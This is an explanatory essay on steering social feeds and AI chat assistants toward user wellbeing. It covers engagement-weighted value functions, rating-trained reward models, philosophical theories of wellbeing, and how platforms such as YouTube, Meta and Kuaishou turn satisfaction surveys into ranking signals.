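# Optimizing products and AI assistants for measured user wellbeing and long-term satisfaction

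## From engagement to wellbeing: how a product is steered

Wellbeing optimization is the attempt to build digital products, such as social media feeds, video apps and AI chat assistants, that are good for the people who use them. Most companies instead record what people click, watch and come back to, and adjust the product to raise those numbers. Some have added surveys that ask whether a post was worth the reader's time, questionnaires about life satisfaction, and limits that a new feature must not breach. People disagree about whether this does much good. The measures are hard to get right, and a company that decides what is good for its users takes on a fair amount of power over them.

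Most of the disagreements depend on details of how companies steer a product, and those details are easiest to see in a feed.

### Inside a feed

A feed is a list of posts or videos that software picks and orders separately for each user. The software first narrows the available posts and videos to a few hundred candidates. A machine-learning model then estimates how likely the user is to like each candidate, comment on it, watch it to the end and so on. Engagement means actions like these that a user takes in a product. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* (2023), the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan summarizes the model's job as working out how similar users engaged with similar posts.

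That leaves a dozen or so predictions per post, and the software needs a single number to sort by. A formula called the value function supplies it:

score = (weight₁ × probability of action₁) + (weight₂ × probability of action₂) + …

The social network X publishes a description of how it ranks posts. The May 2026 version lists 15 predicted user actions, including liking, replying, reposting, lingering on a post and blocking its author (X, 2026). Blocks, mutes and reports carry negative weights, so a post that will probably annoy the user ranks lower.

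The weights strongly affect how posts rank, and people at Facebook set them by hand. In 2018 Facebook counted one reshare as 30 likes. In an invented example, a holiday photo has a 4% chance of a like and a 0.05% chance of a reshare, while an angry political post has a 1% chance of a like and a 0.2% chance of a reshare. At one point per percent chance of a like and 30 per percent chance of a reshare, the photo scores 4 + 1.5 = 5.5 and the political post scores 1 + 6 = 7, so the political post ranks higher. In 2020, after finding that viral posts were much more likely to contain misinformation, Facebook cut the reshare weight to 1.5. With the same predicted behavior, the photo would then score about 4.1 and the political post 1.3, so the photo would rank higher.

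Platforms use engagement mainly because the data is so plentiful. Every post a person scrolls past produces a record, whereas few people answer surveys. Ranking by engagement also seems to keep people around. Twitter kept a random group of users on a chronological feed from 2016, and those users saw about 38% fewer posts a day, according to *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024). That gap reflects Twitter's whole ranking system, which used more than engagement predictions. The paper came out of a daylong workshop with 18 participants, many of them from the large platforms. It is unusually frank about industry practice, though some of its claims rest on what participants reported at the workshop.

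### Four things "maximize" can mean

People often say that a platform "maximizes engagement" or "maximizes watch time". Cunningham and colleagues point out that this could describe any of four decisions, which different people make on different timescales.

| Level of objective | What it decides | Timescale | Typical measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topline | Goals for the whole company or a team | Ongoing | Daily active users, revenue, share of views going to rule-breaking content |
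| Holdback | Whether a team's work over a period paid off | 6–12 months | Change in posts seen, in daily users, in quality |
| Launch | Whether to release a particular feature | 1–2 weeks | Change in clicks, in posts seen, in quality |
| Value function | Which post this user sees next | Immediate | Predicted chance of a click, predicted quality |

"Quality" here means a score that an item gets regardless of who sees it, such as a rating for spam or for informativeness. The company decides whether to launch a change based on an A/B test, in which it gives random groups of users different versions of the product and compares them. The holdback objective uses a longer test, in which the company keeps a random group, the holdout, on the old version for months and measures how far everyone else has moved away from that group.

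A critic who says a platform maximizes engagement and a spokesperson who denies it can both be right, because the critic may mean the value function and the spokesperson the topline goal, such as daily users or revenue. The value function and the topline goal can also conflict. Facebook once gave a random group of users a feed without many of its quality terms, including the ones that push down clickbait. After a month these users were more active by most measures and saw about 0.4% more posts, but after two years they were less active than everyone else. A team that judged the change by a two-week test would have dropped quality terms that increased activity over two years.

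A company might avoid such conflicts by finding the weights in the value function that best serve the long-run goal, but Cunningham and colleagues report no consensus on how to do this. Learning the weights from experiments takes many large, long-running tests, so a company can try only a few combinations. Estimates from ordinary usage data are more precise but biased, because heavy and light users differ in unrecorded ways.

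A/B tests also miss some of the reasons people quit an app. In his essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan imagines several people who quit. One found the recommendations dull, and another enjoyed them in the moment but felt bad afterward. A test that counts who opens the app on a given day can detect both losses. It is much harder to detect the loss of someone who decides after six months that the app was entertaining but of no lasting benefit, since the company has made countless changes by then and can rarely run a test that long. An A/B test can't detect the loss of someone who leaves because of news reports about harm to democracy, because the method assumes that what happens to one group doesn't affect the other, and damage to an election affects both.

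### How ratings train a chat assistant

A chat assistant writes its own answers instead of sorting existing posts, and developers steer it largely through ratings. In the standard method, people compare two answers to the same question and mark the better one. The developer uses many such comparisons to train a reward model, which gives any answer a numerical score. Training adjusts the scores until the gap between two answers predicts how often people prefer one to the other. The predicted chance that people prefer answer A to answer B is 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B)), which is 50% when the scores are equal and about 73% when A leads by one point. The developer then has the assistant answer a large number of questions, scores the answers with the reward model, and adjusts the assistant's parameters so that high-scoring answers become more likely. Developers usually add a penalty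 for drifting too far from the original assistant, because without one the process tends to find odd answers that score well but that people dislike. The ratings can come from paid raters, from users who press a thumbs-up button, or from another AI model following written rules. The reward model does roughly the job of a feed's value function, except that a value function only chooses among things other people have made, while a reward model changes what the assistant makes. Developers can also run A/B tests on each new version and set company goals for daily users or revenue, so "maximize" can refer to different levels for assistants too.

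### The two-hour viewer

Suppose a person watches short videos on an app from ten in the evening until midnight. When the app asks about some of them, the person rates them funny. The next day the person wakes up tired and wishes the evening had gone differently, but later opens the app again.

Engagement was very high. At 20 seconds a video, the person watched 360 videos in two hours, and the company recorded how long they spent on each. Retention, meaning whether a user comes back over days, weeks or months, also looks fine, because the person counts as an active user on both days. Satisfaction, the user's own rating of an item, a session or a product, looks fine too. The evening looks bad only on regret, the user's later judgment that time or attention was badly spent.

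The regret is also easy to miss. An item-level survey, which covers one piece of content, would record only that the videos were funny. A session-level survey, which covers one visit, might pick up the regret if it appeared at the start of the next visit, as it does on some platforms. A user-level survey covers the product or the person's life as a whole, so one bad evening may not show up.

Wellbeing means how well a person's life is going for that person, and none of these numbers is enough to determine it. If the viewer has an exam in the morning and does this every night, the evening was probably bad for them. If the viewer has just come through an awful week and laughed for the first time in days, it may have been good for them, and the regret may come more from a belief that rest is laziness than from any harm. Someone else might never regret such evenings while their sleep and friendships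 slowly deteriorate. Engagement, retention, satisfaction and regret are all proxies, measurable quantities that stand in for wellbeing, and each can fail to track it in a different way.

### How companies changed their measures

The first recommender systems asked people for ratings. GroupLens, which helped readers navigate the Usenet discussion forums in the mid-1990s, collected ratings that took a single keystroke, and Netflix later used stars. *Beyond Engagement*, Partnership on AI's account of a 2020 workshop, recounts that designers turned to clicks and purchases because most people would not rate everything they read or watched. This gave designers far more data, but it also encouraged clickbait, because a click doesn't show that something was worth reading.

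Until 2012, YouTube recommended videos according to the clicks they received, which rewarded misleading titles and suggestive thumbnails. That March, YouTube announced in *Changes to Related and Recommended Videos* (2012) that recommendations would be based mainly on watch time. Views immediately dropped 20%. Later that year, in *YouTube Now: Why We Focus on Watch Time*, YouTube explained that it took more watching as a sign that viewers were happier with what they had found, and noted that more watching would also bring in more revenue for its partners. The two-hour viewer is a counterexample to the claim about happiness, though perhaps not to the one about revenue.

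Cunningham and colleagues list the 2012 change as one that raised long-run retention, citing YouTube's later account of its recommender, *On YouTube's recommendation system* (2021). That account reports the fall in views but no retention figure, so the claim has less support than the citation suggests. YouTube does concede there that watch time has the same kind of flaw as clicks. Cristos Goodrow, who had worked on the recommender for over a decade, described staying up late watching random videos when he could have been learning a language. The company's remedy was to ask viewers for star ratings and count only the time spent on videos that got four or five stars. But if the two-hour viewer gave every funny video four stars, the whole evening would still count.

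In 2013 Tristan Harris, a design ethicist at YouTube's parent company, Google, made a slide presentation called *A Call to Minimize Distraction & Respect Users' Attention*, in which he argued that small design choices such as push notifications and endless scrolling become huge distractions once enough people use them. The presentation spread through the company and launched a movement called Time Well Spent. In 2018 Harris founded the Center for Humane Technology with Aza Raskin and Randima Fernando.

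On January 11, 2018, Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said he was changing the goal he gave product teams from helping people find relevant content to helping them have more meaningful social interactions. He expected time spent on Facebook to fall in the short term, according to Fortune's *Mark Zuckerberg Promises to Make Your Facebook Feed ‘More Meaningful’* (2018), and he wanted the company's services to be good for people's wellbeing as well as fun. The head of News Feed, Mosseri (2018), explained in *Bringing People Closer Together* that the ranking would favor friends and family over publishers, and would favor posts likely to start a conversation. He also said Facebook would keep demoting posts that goad people into commenting, which suggests the company saw that others might game the new measure.

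Zuckerberg announced a new topline goal, but the value function underneath was still a weighted sum of predicted likes, reactions, comments and reshares, adjusted for how close the user was to the person posting. That adjustment did give weight to something other than engagement, and Narayanan reads it as an attempt to favor friends and family even at some short-term loss. Most of the new formula, though, just reweighted engagement. When Facebook surveyed 100,000 people that year, it found no difference in general wellbeing between users with the new ranking and a group held out from it for six months.

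Within months, Apple and Alphabet, Google's parent company, released dashboards that show people how long they spend on their phones, and Facebook and Instagram added their own in August 2018. Quartz's *Technology's "Time Well Spent" movement has lost its meaning* called these tools cosmetic and said a social movement had turned into a marketing strategy. Harris objected that a company funded by advertising will always have a reason to maximize time spent. His objection has some merit, since a dashboard shows users their minutes without changing the value function. But some people do want to know how long they spend, and seeing the number makes it easier to act on.

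In the 2020s the focus moved to chatbots. The Center for Humane Technology's *About Us* page applies its diagnosis of social media to generative AI, on the grounds that the incentives are similar. The incentives may be similar, but the products differ. A feed can hold a person's attention with other people's posts, while a chatbot answers the person directly, and some users come to it for company.

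### What people choose and what is good for them

All these changes of measure have to deal with the difference between a person's choices and their interests. Choices are what someone does or picks, such as opening the app, watching the next video or coming back. Interests are what makes that person's life go better. The two often coincide, and then engagement is a decent guide to interests. They seem to differ for the two-hour viewer, who chose every video but, by their own account the next morning, seems to have been worse off for it.

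One response is to look for choices that better reflect what people want. The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Long-Term User Value* (2025) proposes that platforms serve people's deliberate, forward-looking preferences and learn them from settings, followed accounts and surveys. On this view, high engagement does not by itself show that recommendations serve people, and widespread regret or loss of self-control is a sign that the design has failed. This approach would handle the two-hour viewer reasonably well, because on reflection the person thinks the evening was a mistake.

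But people can be wrong about their own good even on reflection. A viewer who stays up late watching and never regrets the lost sleep will not report a problem in a survey. To say that the product serves this viewer badly, someone else has to decide what is good for them, beyond what they choose or would choose. A company that relies only on users' choices avoids that responsibility, but it counts every late night as a success unless the user objects. Much of the case for and against wellbeing metrics depends on whether it seems worse to overlook such harm or to impose a mistaken idea of what is good for users.

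## What wellbeing is, and which theory a metric assumes

Anyone who thinks a late night of watching videos was bad for the viewer, whatever the viewer says, has some idea of what makes a life go well. Philosophers have developed several theories of wellbeing, which count only what is good for a person in itself. *The philosophy of wellbeing* (Happier Lives Institute, 2025) notes that wealth is valuable only as a means to something else, so these theories exclude it. Being good for someone also differs from being morally good. For example, giving money to charity may be right without making the giver better off.

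Philosophers usually sort theories of wellbeing into hedonism, desire theories and objective lists. Social scientists often work with another idea, life satisfaction. The theories disagree about which things are good for people and why. A hedonist and a desire theorist can agree that a funny video did the viewer good, but the hedonist thinks this is because it was pleasant, and the desire theorist because the viewer wanted it. The difference matters to a product team when a video is pleasant but unwanted, or the reverse.

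### Hedonism

According to hedonism, wellbeing is the greatest balance of pleasure over pain. Jeremy Bentham, its best-known modern defender, held that the value of an experience depends mainly on its duration and intensity. In principle, then, one could calculate the value of a day: three hours of mild pleasure at +2 an hour and one hour of pain at −4 would total +2. The view is appealing because it is hard to see how something benefits a person who never enjoys it or anything that comes of it.

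Adding up pleasure over time causes a problem, though. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* entry describes a choice between eighty years of fulfilling human life and the life of a barely sentient oyster, which feels faint pleasure for as long as one likes. On Bentham's view, a long enough oyster life must be better. Likewise, enough hours of faintly pleasant scrolling would make up for missing almost everything else.

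Robert Nozick (1974), in *The Experience Machine*, imagined a machine that stimulates the brain of a person floating in a tank, so that the person believes they are writing a great novel or making a friend. If only experiences mattered, everyone should plug in for life. Nozick thought we would refuse, because we want to do things, to be a certain sort of person, and to have contact with a reality that people did not construct. In 1989 he added that few of us would wish our children a life full of satisfactions if the spouse they believed faithful was having affairs and the friends they believed admired them mocked them in private, even if the children never found out.

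Hedonists have a decent reply to Nozick's experience machine. People who think only about their own pleasure tend to get less of it, while someone absorbed in a game for its own sake enjoys it more. So a hedonist would expect people to care about real achievements and friends, and to be reluctant to use the machine, even if pleasure is all that benefits them. The encyclopedia treats the dispute as unresolved. Nozick was also asking about a whole life on the machine, and thought its pleasures might be quite acceptable in limited doses. His argument therefore counts against an app that someone more or less lives in, and much less against an evening of funny videos.

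### Desire theories

On a desire theory, a person's life goes well to the extent that they get what they want. This explains the refusal to plug in, since someone who wants to write a novel would not actually write one in the tank. Economists adopted the idea for a more practical reason. Pleasure is hard to observe, but they can infer what people want from their choices. Engagement metrics rest on similar reasoning. If a user picked one video when another was available, the company assumes the chosen video is better for that user.

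The economist Amartya Sen (1985), in *The Standard of Living*, objected that equating wellbeing with what people choose "confounds choosing with benefiting". People choose things for national pride, or for the sake of a great-aunt. A user who stays in a group chat until two in the morning to comfort a friend produces a lot of engagement that may have little to do with the user's own good.

Desires that people have for themselves can also be a poor guide to their wellbeing. Derek Parfit (1984), in *What Makes Someone's Life Go Best*, imagines giving someone an addictive drug that brings neither pleasure nor pain. The person wakes every morning with an intense desire for another dose, and always has one available. If wellbeing is the sum of fulfilled desires, the addict's life has improved, because each day now contains a very strong desire and its satisfaction. Parfit finds this implausible.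 By the same reasoning, an app that uses a notification badge to create an urge to check, and then lets the user satisfy it, adds to the user's wellbeing, and the company records each check as a success.

Parfit's solution is to count only global preferences, meaning preferences about one's life, or a stretch of it, as a whole. The addict would prefer not to be an addict, and the two-hour viewer may have wanted to watch every video but not to spend evenings that way. But global preferences can rest on ignorance. The encyclopedia's example is an orphan raised in a monastery who chooses to remain a monk because he has no idea what life outside is like. An informed-desire theorist therefore asks what a person would want if they knew all the relevant facts. This still leaves John Rawls's famous case of a brilliant mathematician who knows all the options and most wants to count blades of grass.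 Some philosophers accept that counting grass would then be the best life for that person. Others conclude that wanting something doesn't make it good, even when the person is fully informed.

Parfit also argues that not regretting a choice doesn't show it was the better one. Suppose he stays home to read *King Lear* instead of going to a party, and never regrets it. He might never have regretted the party either, so if a lack of regret proved that the chosen evening was better, each evening would be better than the other. The evenings should instead be compared by how glad he would have been in each case. Similarly, a user who reports no regret in a survey hasn't shown what a different evening or feed would have been like. An A/B test comes closer, since the company can compare how glad people are under two versions, though only for groups.

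Deprivation raises a harder problem, because it can reduce what people want. Sen describes someone poor, overworked and ill whom religion, propaganda or cultural pressure has made content, and notes that downtrodden people often adjust their desires to what they can get. In *Women and Human Development*, the philosopher Martha Nussbaum describes meeting severely malnourished women in Andhra Pradesh, India, whose village had no reliable clean water. Before a government program reached them, they apparently felt no anger about this and did not think of themselves as malnourished. Afterward they were much more discontented and demanded clean water, electricity and a health visitor. Satisfaction surveys before and after the program might well have suggested that it failed. But the women were glad of the changes and would not have gone back, so a survey asking them to compare the two situations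 would probably have suggested that it succeeded.

### Objective lists, needs and flourishing

The example of Nussbaum's women makes objective list theories more appealing. On these theories, certain things are good or bad for people whether or not they want them. Parfit's examples of good things include knowledge, developing one's abilities and being a good parent, and his bad things include being betrayed, manipulated or deceived. Perfectionists, who follow Aristotle and whose views psychologists often call eudaimonic, think the good things are good because they develop human nature. Others think they are good because they meet basic needs. Sen looks at what a person can do and be, such as being well nourished or appearing in public without shame. He calls these functionings, and the ability to achieve them capabilities.

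The best argument for an objective list theory is that it gets the order of explanation right. People don't want to be deceived, and it seems more natural to say they don't want it because it is bad for them than to say it is bad for them because they don't want it. The usual objection is that a list is elitist, since it seems odd to tell someone that opera is improving their life when they neither like it nor want it. Some theorists respond with a hybrid view, on which the items on the list benefit only people who also enjoy or want them. Others put autonomy on the list. Whether something is good for people is also a separate question from whether anyone should impose it on them.

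Valerie Tiberius, a philosopher who works closely with psychologists, describes a trade-off in *How Theories of Well-Being Can Help Us Help*. The more a theory defines wellbeing by people's own psychology, the less it looks like an ideal worth aiming at. Moving toward an objective list brings back the worry that a theory will count opera as good for people who don't enjoy it.

### Life satisfaction

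On a life satisfaction theory, a person is doing well if they judge their life as a whole favorably by their own standards. This suits surveys, because respondents decide for themselves how much a friendship is worth against a career. But Sen's contented, overworked person would score well. The philosopher Michael Plant argues in *Life satisfaction and its discontents* that life satisfaction theories are a type of global desire theory, and that no theory of this subjective sort is plausible. If that is right, asking people to rate their whole lives does not avoid the problem of adapted desires.

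### What a product question assumes

Every measure a company might use fits one of these theories better than the others, even if the product team had no theory in mind. The two-hour viewer from the previous section would get a different wellbeing rating under almost every theory.

| What the company records, asks or sets | Closest theory | What counts as success | Grade for the two-hour viewer |
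|---|---|---|---|
| Clicks and return visits | Desire theory, actual desires | People keep choosing the product | Success |
| "How do you feel right now?" | Hedonism | More pleasant moments and fewer painful ones | Success at 11 p.m., failure the next morning |
| "Was this worth your time?" | Desire theory, considered desires | People endorse the time they spent | Success after each video, failure the next morning |
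| "How satisfied are you with your life?" | Life satisfaction | People rate their lives higher by their own standards | Probably no visible change |
| A loneliness scale | Objective list or needs | Fewer people lack company | Depends on whether the videos replaced company |
| A cap on minutes | Objective list if the company sets it, global desires if the user does | Less time over the limit | Failure if the cap was one hour |

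Some metrics match a theory of wellbeing only loosely. Loneliness scales typically measure how often a person feels left out or short of companionship. This is closer to measuring friendship than a mood question is, but it still measures feelings about friendship, and a person who has given up on having friends may report little loneliness. A count of hours spent with other people would fit an objective list theory better, though it would count time at a dull party as a benefit.

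A cap on minutes limits time spent, which no theory of wellbeing treats as good or bad in itself. A user who sets their own cap is putting a global preference ahead of the wish for one more video. If the company sets the cap for everyone, it has decided that sleep, work or other people matter more than what the user would have watched.

### Four hard cases

Suppose a widow opens a feed two weeks after the funeral, and the company has tuned it to lift her mood. She says she feels a bit better. A hedonist would count this as a gain unless putting off the grief makes the following months worse. Nozick would hesitate, because he thought we want our emotions to fit the facts, and she has every reason to be sad. A desire theorist would ask what she came for, since she may have wanted an hour off or a chance to look through old photographs and cry. A survey question about her mood would favor the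 hour off in either case. Asking whether the visit was worth her time at least lets her answer by what she wanted.

*Position* (Anderson, Kumar and colleagues, 2026), a position paper about chat assistants, gives the example of an athlete who feels intense discomfort in the gym and then pride at a personal record. This is less of a problem for hedonism than for badly timed surveys. Suppose the athlete's mood is −3 during forty minutes of effort and +1 during three hours of pride. Added up minute by minute, the total is −120 + 180 = +60, but a mood survey during the last set would catch only the pain. A case Parfit borrows is much harder for the hedonist. Near the end of his life, Sigmund Freud refused painkillers because he preferred thinking in torment to a confused euphoria. He could expect no later pleasure to make up for the pain, so a simple hedonist has to say that he chose badly. Parfit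 thinks that a theory based on preferences can imply that Freud's life went better as he preferred it, which is easier to believe.

Suppose someone talks to a chatbot every evening, sees no friends and says they are happy. The product would score well on mood, life satisfaction and retention, and may score well on a loneliness scale too. On most objective-list theories, though, this person lacks friendship, one of the main goods in life. Nozick's argument about deception doesn't quite settle the matter, since the user may know that the chatbot is software. Parfit's version of desire theory gives a more exact answer, because it counts people's desires about their own lives even when they never learn whether those desires were fulfilled. If the user wants someone to care about them and nobody does, that desire is unfulfilled however the conversations feel, but a user who only wants pleasant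 conversation has what they want. It also matters whether this person has given up on friends as out of reach, like the downtrodden people Sen describes, or has had good friendships and prefers the chatbot.

*Alignment Myopia in Generative AI* (Denton, Davani et al., 2026) treats companionship and relief from loneliness as near-term benefits, and social withdrawal and weaker social skills as long-term risks. It divides wellbeing into cognitive capacity, social health, emotional state, and identity and agency, which is close to an objective-list theory. Measures of wellbeing also don't always change together. In a trial where people abstained from AI, loneliness fell but mood did not change.

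Some people play competitive online games mainly to climb the rankings, and are tense and irritable for much of the time. A company that optimizes for enjoyment might secretly match them against weak computer-controlled opponents, so that they win more and feel better. But they wanted to beat people, so on Parfit's view this is bad for them even if they never find out. The trick is a small version of the experience machine. A hedonist could object that it would ruin the fun if players found out, but then whether it is wrong depends on their finding out. On a global desire theory, though, even a real victory does little for a player who would, on reflection, give up the whole pursuit. Asking that player about enjoyment might reveal a problem that the win rate hides.

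### Can a company measure wellbeing without taking sides?

Most product teams would like to avoid all this. Their best argument for doing so runs roughly as follows:

1. Reasonable people disagree about what wellbeing is, and a company or government should avoid imposing its own view.
2. In practice, the major theories agree on what matters most for most people. Having friends and not being miserable, for instance, come out well on all of them.
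3. Good measures based on different theories will therefore tend to rise and fall together.
4. So a product team can choose a well-tested measure and use it to improve people's lives without deciding which theory is true.

Tiberius and Daniel Haybron, another philosopher of wellbeing, claim that the theories agree in practice, which is plausible. Severe depression is bad on any of the theories, and a product that causes it fails by any sensible measure. Anderson and colleagues take a similar view in calling for an optional assistant mode tuned to long-term wellbeing. They don't commit to one philosophical theory, and they propose tracking regret, progress toward goals, relationships and accurate beliefs, among other things. But regret and progress toward goals fit desire theories, while accurate beliefs and relationships look more like items on an objective list. If the person with the chatbot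 reports less regret but has fewer relationships, the developer must decide which counts for more, and that means favoring one theory over another.

The argument is weakest where it moves from agreement in ordinary cases to a measure that a company can use to guide its decisions. *A Reformed Division of Labor for the Science of Well-Being* (Fumagalli, 2022) documents that even measures of the same kind of wellbeing diverge. For example, people's reports in the moment differ from their later recollections. Better instruments will remove some of these gaps. Others exist because researchers disagree about whether subjective wellbeing means feelings alone or also people's judgments about those feelings, and no instrument can settle that.

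Optimization makes the gaps worse. Suppose that people who feel good usually have friends. A team that tests hundreds of changes and keeps the ones that raise mood will probably keep some that do nothing for friendship, just as the secret computer opponents raise enjoyment without real wins. This is a Goodhart effect, in which optimizing a proxy weakens its link to the goal. So even a strong correlation today is limited evidence of what will happen once a company targets one of the measures.

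Gil Hersch's *No Theory-Free Lunches in Well-Being Policy* argues that no account can give useful guidance about wellbeing as a whole, and not just a part such as mental health, without relying on a theory of wellbeing. One attempt at a neutral account that Hersch examines treats people's choices as evidence of their good, provided that they have true beliefs about the options, judge competently what is good for them and are aiming at their own good. But similar conditions would also justify using satisfaction scores. When both sets of conditions hold and the two measures favor different policies, the account gives no way to choose between them. A company could face this problem if a feed change brought people back more often but lowered their ratings the next morning.

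Haybron and Tiberius's more careful proposal is pragmatic subjectivism. On this view, policymakers should promote what the people affected see as good for them, such as pleasure for a hedonist or excellence for an Aristotelian, and should go by people's settled values about their own welfare, not their passing preferences. Hersch replies that someone still has to decide which of a person's values concern their own welfare, which is hard without a theory. He grants that his objections lapse if policymakers keep to matters on which the theories agree and most people share the same values. A company that kept to this limit could still act against products that make people miserable, but it would have little help in deciding what to do about the contented chatbot user.

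Hersch's compromise is to define wellbeing, for policy purposes, as experiences that are true to reality and that the person endorses. Playing against secret computer opponents fails this test. Talking to a chatbot probably passes if the user knows it is a chatbot, though an objective list theorist would reject that conclusion. So Hersch also takes a side, but does so openly.

The philosopher of science Anna Alexandrova suggests that we stop looking for one measure of wellbeing that suits everybody. In *Is there a single concept of well-being?*, she points out that a development economist, a doctor and a close friend all use different standards when they ask how someone is doing. Researchers therefore need what she calls mid-level theories, which cover a particular kind of person in a particular situation. CRASSH's *Anna Alexandrova on measuring well-being and alternatives to technocracy*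 mentions stages of infant development as an indicator of child wellbeing, and signs of physical discomfort as an indicator of wellbeing in palliative care.

This doesn't make the measures neutral. In *Can the Science of Well-Being Be Objective?*, Alexandrova calls an empirical finding a "mixed claim" if its key terms depend on a standard of what is good. "This feed lowered wellbeing" would be one. Alexandrova wants scientists to keep such claims and develop principles for using them legitimately. This seems workable for a product with a narrow purpose. The maker of a reading tutor for eight-year-olds can measure reading, curiosity and distress, explain why those matter at that age, and let parents and teachers argue about it.

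The right measure for a general product is less clear. Hersch agrees that a health minister may need only a measure suited to health, but points out that whoever divides the budget between health and education has to compare the two. A company choosing whether to assign engineers to sleep reminders or friend recommendations has the same problem. With a chat assistant, the problem arises even for a single user, who may ask for help with a spreadsheet, a breakup and a training plan on the same evening. The developer has to decide which standard applies to each request, and what to do when standards conflict, such as when the user would sleep better by ending the conversation about the breakup.

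## How satisfaction and regret surveys become ranking signals

Even a well-chosen survey question gets answers about almost none of the videos a company has to rank. Five of the seven platforms at Cunningham and colleagues' workshop were using item-level surveys anyway, and the companies that publish their methods follow similar steps. They ask a random sample of users about an item those users have just seen, train a model to predict how everyone else would have answered, add the weighted prediction to the value function, and A/B test the result.

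### Getting from a few answers to a score for everything

The Chinese short-video company Kuaishou asks "Are you satisfied with this video?" in a small box at the bottom of the player, and viewers can pick satisfied, dissatisfied or uncertain. Li, He and colleagues (2026), in *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation*, explain that the box appears only after someone has watched seven seconds or half the video, so that people judge something they have seen. Because the question interrupts people, Kuaishou shows it on only about 0.5% of views, and viewers answer fewer than 2% of the questions. A million views therefore produce about 5,000 questions and fewer than 100 answers.

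Survey answers are worth collecting because behavior predicts satisfaction only loosely. In *Reward Shaping for User Satisfaction*, Christakopoulou, Xu and colleagues (2025) compared people's ratings, from one to five, with how much of each item they had finished, using more than two million surveyed interactions on a large platform. People tended to finish more of what they rated highly, but ratings still varied a lot among items finished to the same extent.

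To fill in the missing survey answers, a company trains a model on the ones it has. Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) describes how the company does this for Facebook's short videos. Every day, Meta asks viewers in randomly chosen sessions to rate how well a video matches their interests, on a scale from 1 to 5. Engineers adjust for some kinds of people answering more often than others, convert each answer to yes or no, and train a small model to predict it. The model's inputs include the ranking system's existing predictions of how the user will behave, so in effect Meta learns which patterns of engagement go with a good answer.

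Meta previously used a hand-made rule to guess people's interests. When the rule predicted a match, users agreed 48.3% of the time, compared with 63.2% for the new model. The rule identified 45.4% of the videos that users said matched their interests, and the model identified 66.1%.

That is a clear improvement, but predictions of this kind are still weak. One platform at the workshop reported a typical correlation of about 0.2 between predicted and actual answers, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means perfect prediction. If predictions and answers both follow a bell curve, then for two videos picked at random, the one with the higher prediction will also have the higher actual answer about 56% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

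Weak predictions are more useful than this suggests, because a feed chooses from hundreds of candidates. Under the same assumption, the video with the highest prediction out of 100 would get an answer about half a standard deviation above average. The gain will vary. Several platforms noted that one survey model performed differently across users and across topics, such as cats and politics.

### What the weight decides

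Suppose a feed has to choose between two videos. The company predicts that the user will watch video A for 6 minutes and has a 0.35 chance of giving it a good rating. For video B it predicts 4 minutes and a 0.80 chance. If the value function counts only minutes, A comes first. Now the company adds the survey prediction with a weight of 5:

score = predicted minutes + 5 × chance of a good rating

A scores 6 + 1.75 = 7.75 and B scores 4 + 4 = 8.0, so B ranks first. At a weight of 4, A ranks first again, with 7.4 to B's 7.2. The two tie at a weight of about 4.4, the two-minute difference in watch time divided by the 0.45 difference in the chance of a good rating.

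The weight sets how many predicted minutes of watching the company would give up for a good rating. At a weight of 5, it would give up five minutes for a certain good rating, or half a minute for a ten-percentage-point increase in the chance of one. An A/B test can show how each weight affects minutes and ratings, but not how many minutes a good rating is worth. A company that sees surveys as a way to increase long-run watching will probably choose a different weight from one that values good ratings for their own sake.

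The form of the equation also affects the ranking. A company could apply YouTube's idea of counting only the minutes people spend on highly rated videos by multiplying the two predictions. A then scores 2.1 and B scores 3.2, so B ranks first, and the company doesn't have to choose a weight. But multiplying still strongly favors long videos. A 30-minute video with only a 0.15 chance of a good rating would score 4.5 and beat both.

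*Retentive Relevance*, by Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues, describes a more cautious formula that Meta has also tested. The system adds a fixed bonus when the predicted chance of a favorable answer is above 0.76, subtracts a penalty that grows as the chance falls below 0.38, and makes no adjustment in between. Meta chose the cutoffs so that 80% of the predictions above the upper one and 60% of those below the lower one would be right. Under these rules, video B would get the bonus and video A a tiny penalty, and B would overtake A only if the bonus were worth about two minutes.

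Small services have the same difficulty. *What News Recommendation Research Did (But Mostly Didn't) Teach Us About Building a News Recommender* (Higley, Burke and colleagues, 2025) describes a personalized newsletter whose subscribers state their interest in 14 topics. The team found no straightforward way to balance these stated interests against clicks, and still judges the mix largely by looking over the recommendations.

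### YouTube's satisfaction models

*Recommending What Video to Watch Next* (Kumthekar, Nath and colleagues, 2019) describes a YouTube system that predicts both engagement, such as clicks, and satisfaction, such as likes and ratings. Mozilla, the nonprofit behind the Firefox browser, has cited the paper in arguing that YouTube still puts engagement ahead of people's wellbeing, despite what it says about "time well spent". Knowing the system's objectives doesn't settle that dispute, because a satisfaction objective with a small weight has very little effect on the ranking.

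YouTube later replaced its hand-built formula, whose weights it had tuned by automated search, with the system described in *Learned Ranking Function* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2024). The new system learns from recent viewing histories to predict a user's future satisfaction if they click a given video and if they leave the page without clicking anything. It multiplies the difference by the chance that the user, on reaching the video, clicks it rather than leaves, and sorts videos by the result. People at YouTube still choose the main objective, satisfaction with the videos watched, and set minimum standards for secondary objectives. The software then adjusts the objectives' weights to meet those standards.

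In A/B tests lasting about a week, the first version beat the old formula by 0.21% on YouTube's measure of long-term satisfaction, and a better model of how people scan a page added another 0.66%. Both gains are small, and a week is a short time to measure long-term satisfaction. The objective has lasted, though, and in 2025 YouTube's Todd Beaupré still described viewer satisfaction as an important signal alongside watch time, in an interview covered by Search Engine Journal's *How YouTube's Recommendation System Works In 2025* (2025).

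YouTube also overrules satisfaction in some cases. It says some viewers report being very satisfied with videos claiming that the Earth is flat. Human evaluators rate such material for accuracy and potential harm, and YouTube trains a model on their ratings. It then demotes videos that come close to breaking its rules. After it began doing this in 2019, US watch time on these videos from recommendations of channels people weren't subscribed to fell 70%.

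### What happened in the tests

In 2020, Facebook tested ranking political posts partly by users' predicted answers to a survey question asking whether a post was "worth your time". Views of misinformation fell 12% over 15 days. This is encouraging because the question doesn't mention accuracy, but the test was short and covered only political content.

Cunningham and colleagues point out that a platform can also try different survey questions until it finds an innocuous one that justifies a more controversial demotion. They cite claims by former Facebook employees that the company chose another question, whether a post was "good for the world", because the answers matched its existing measures of misinformation.

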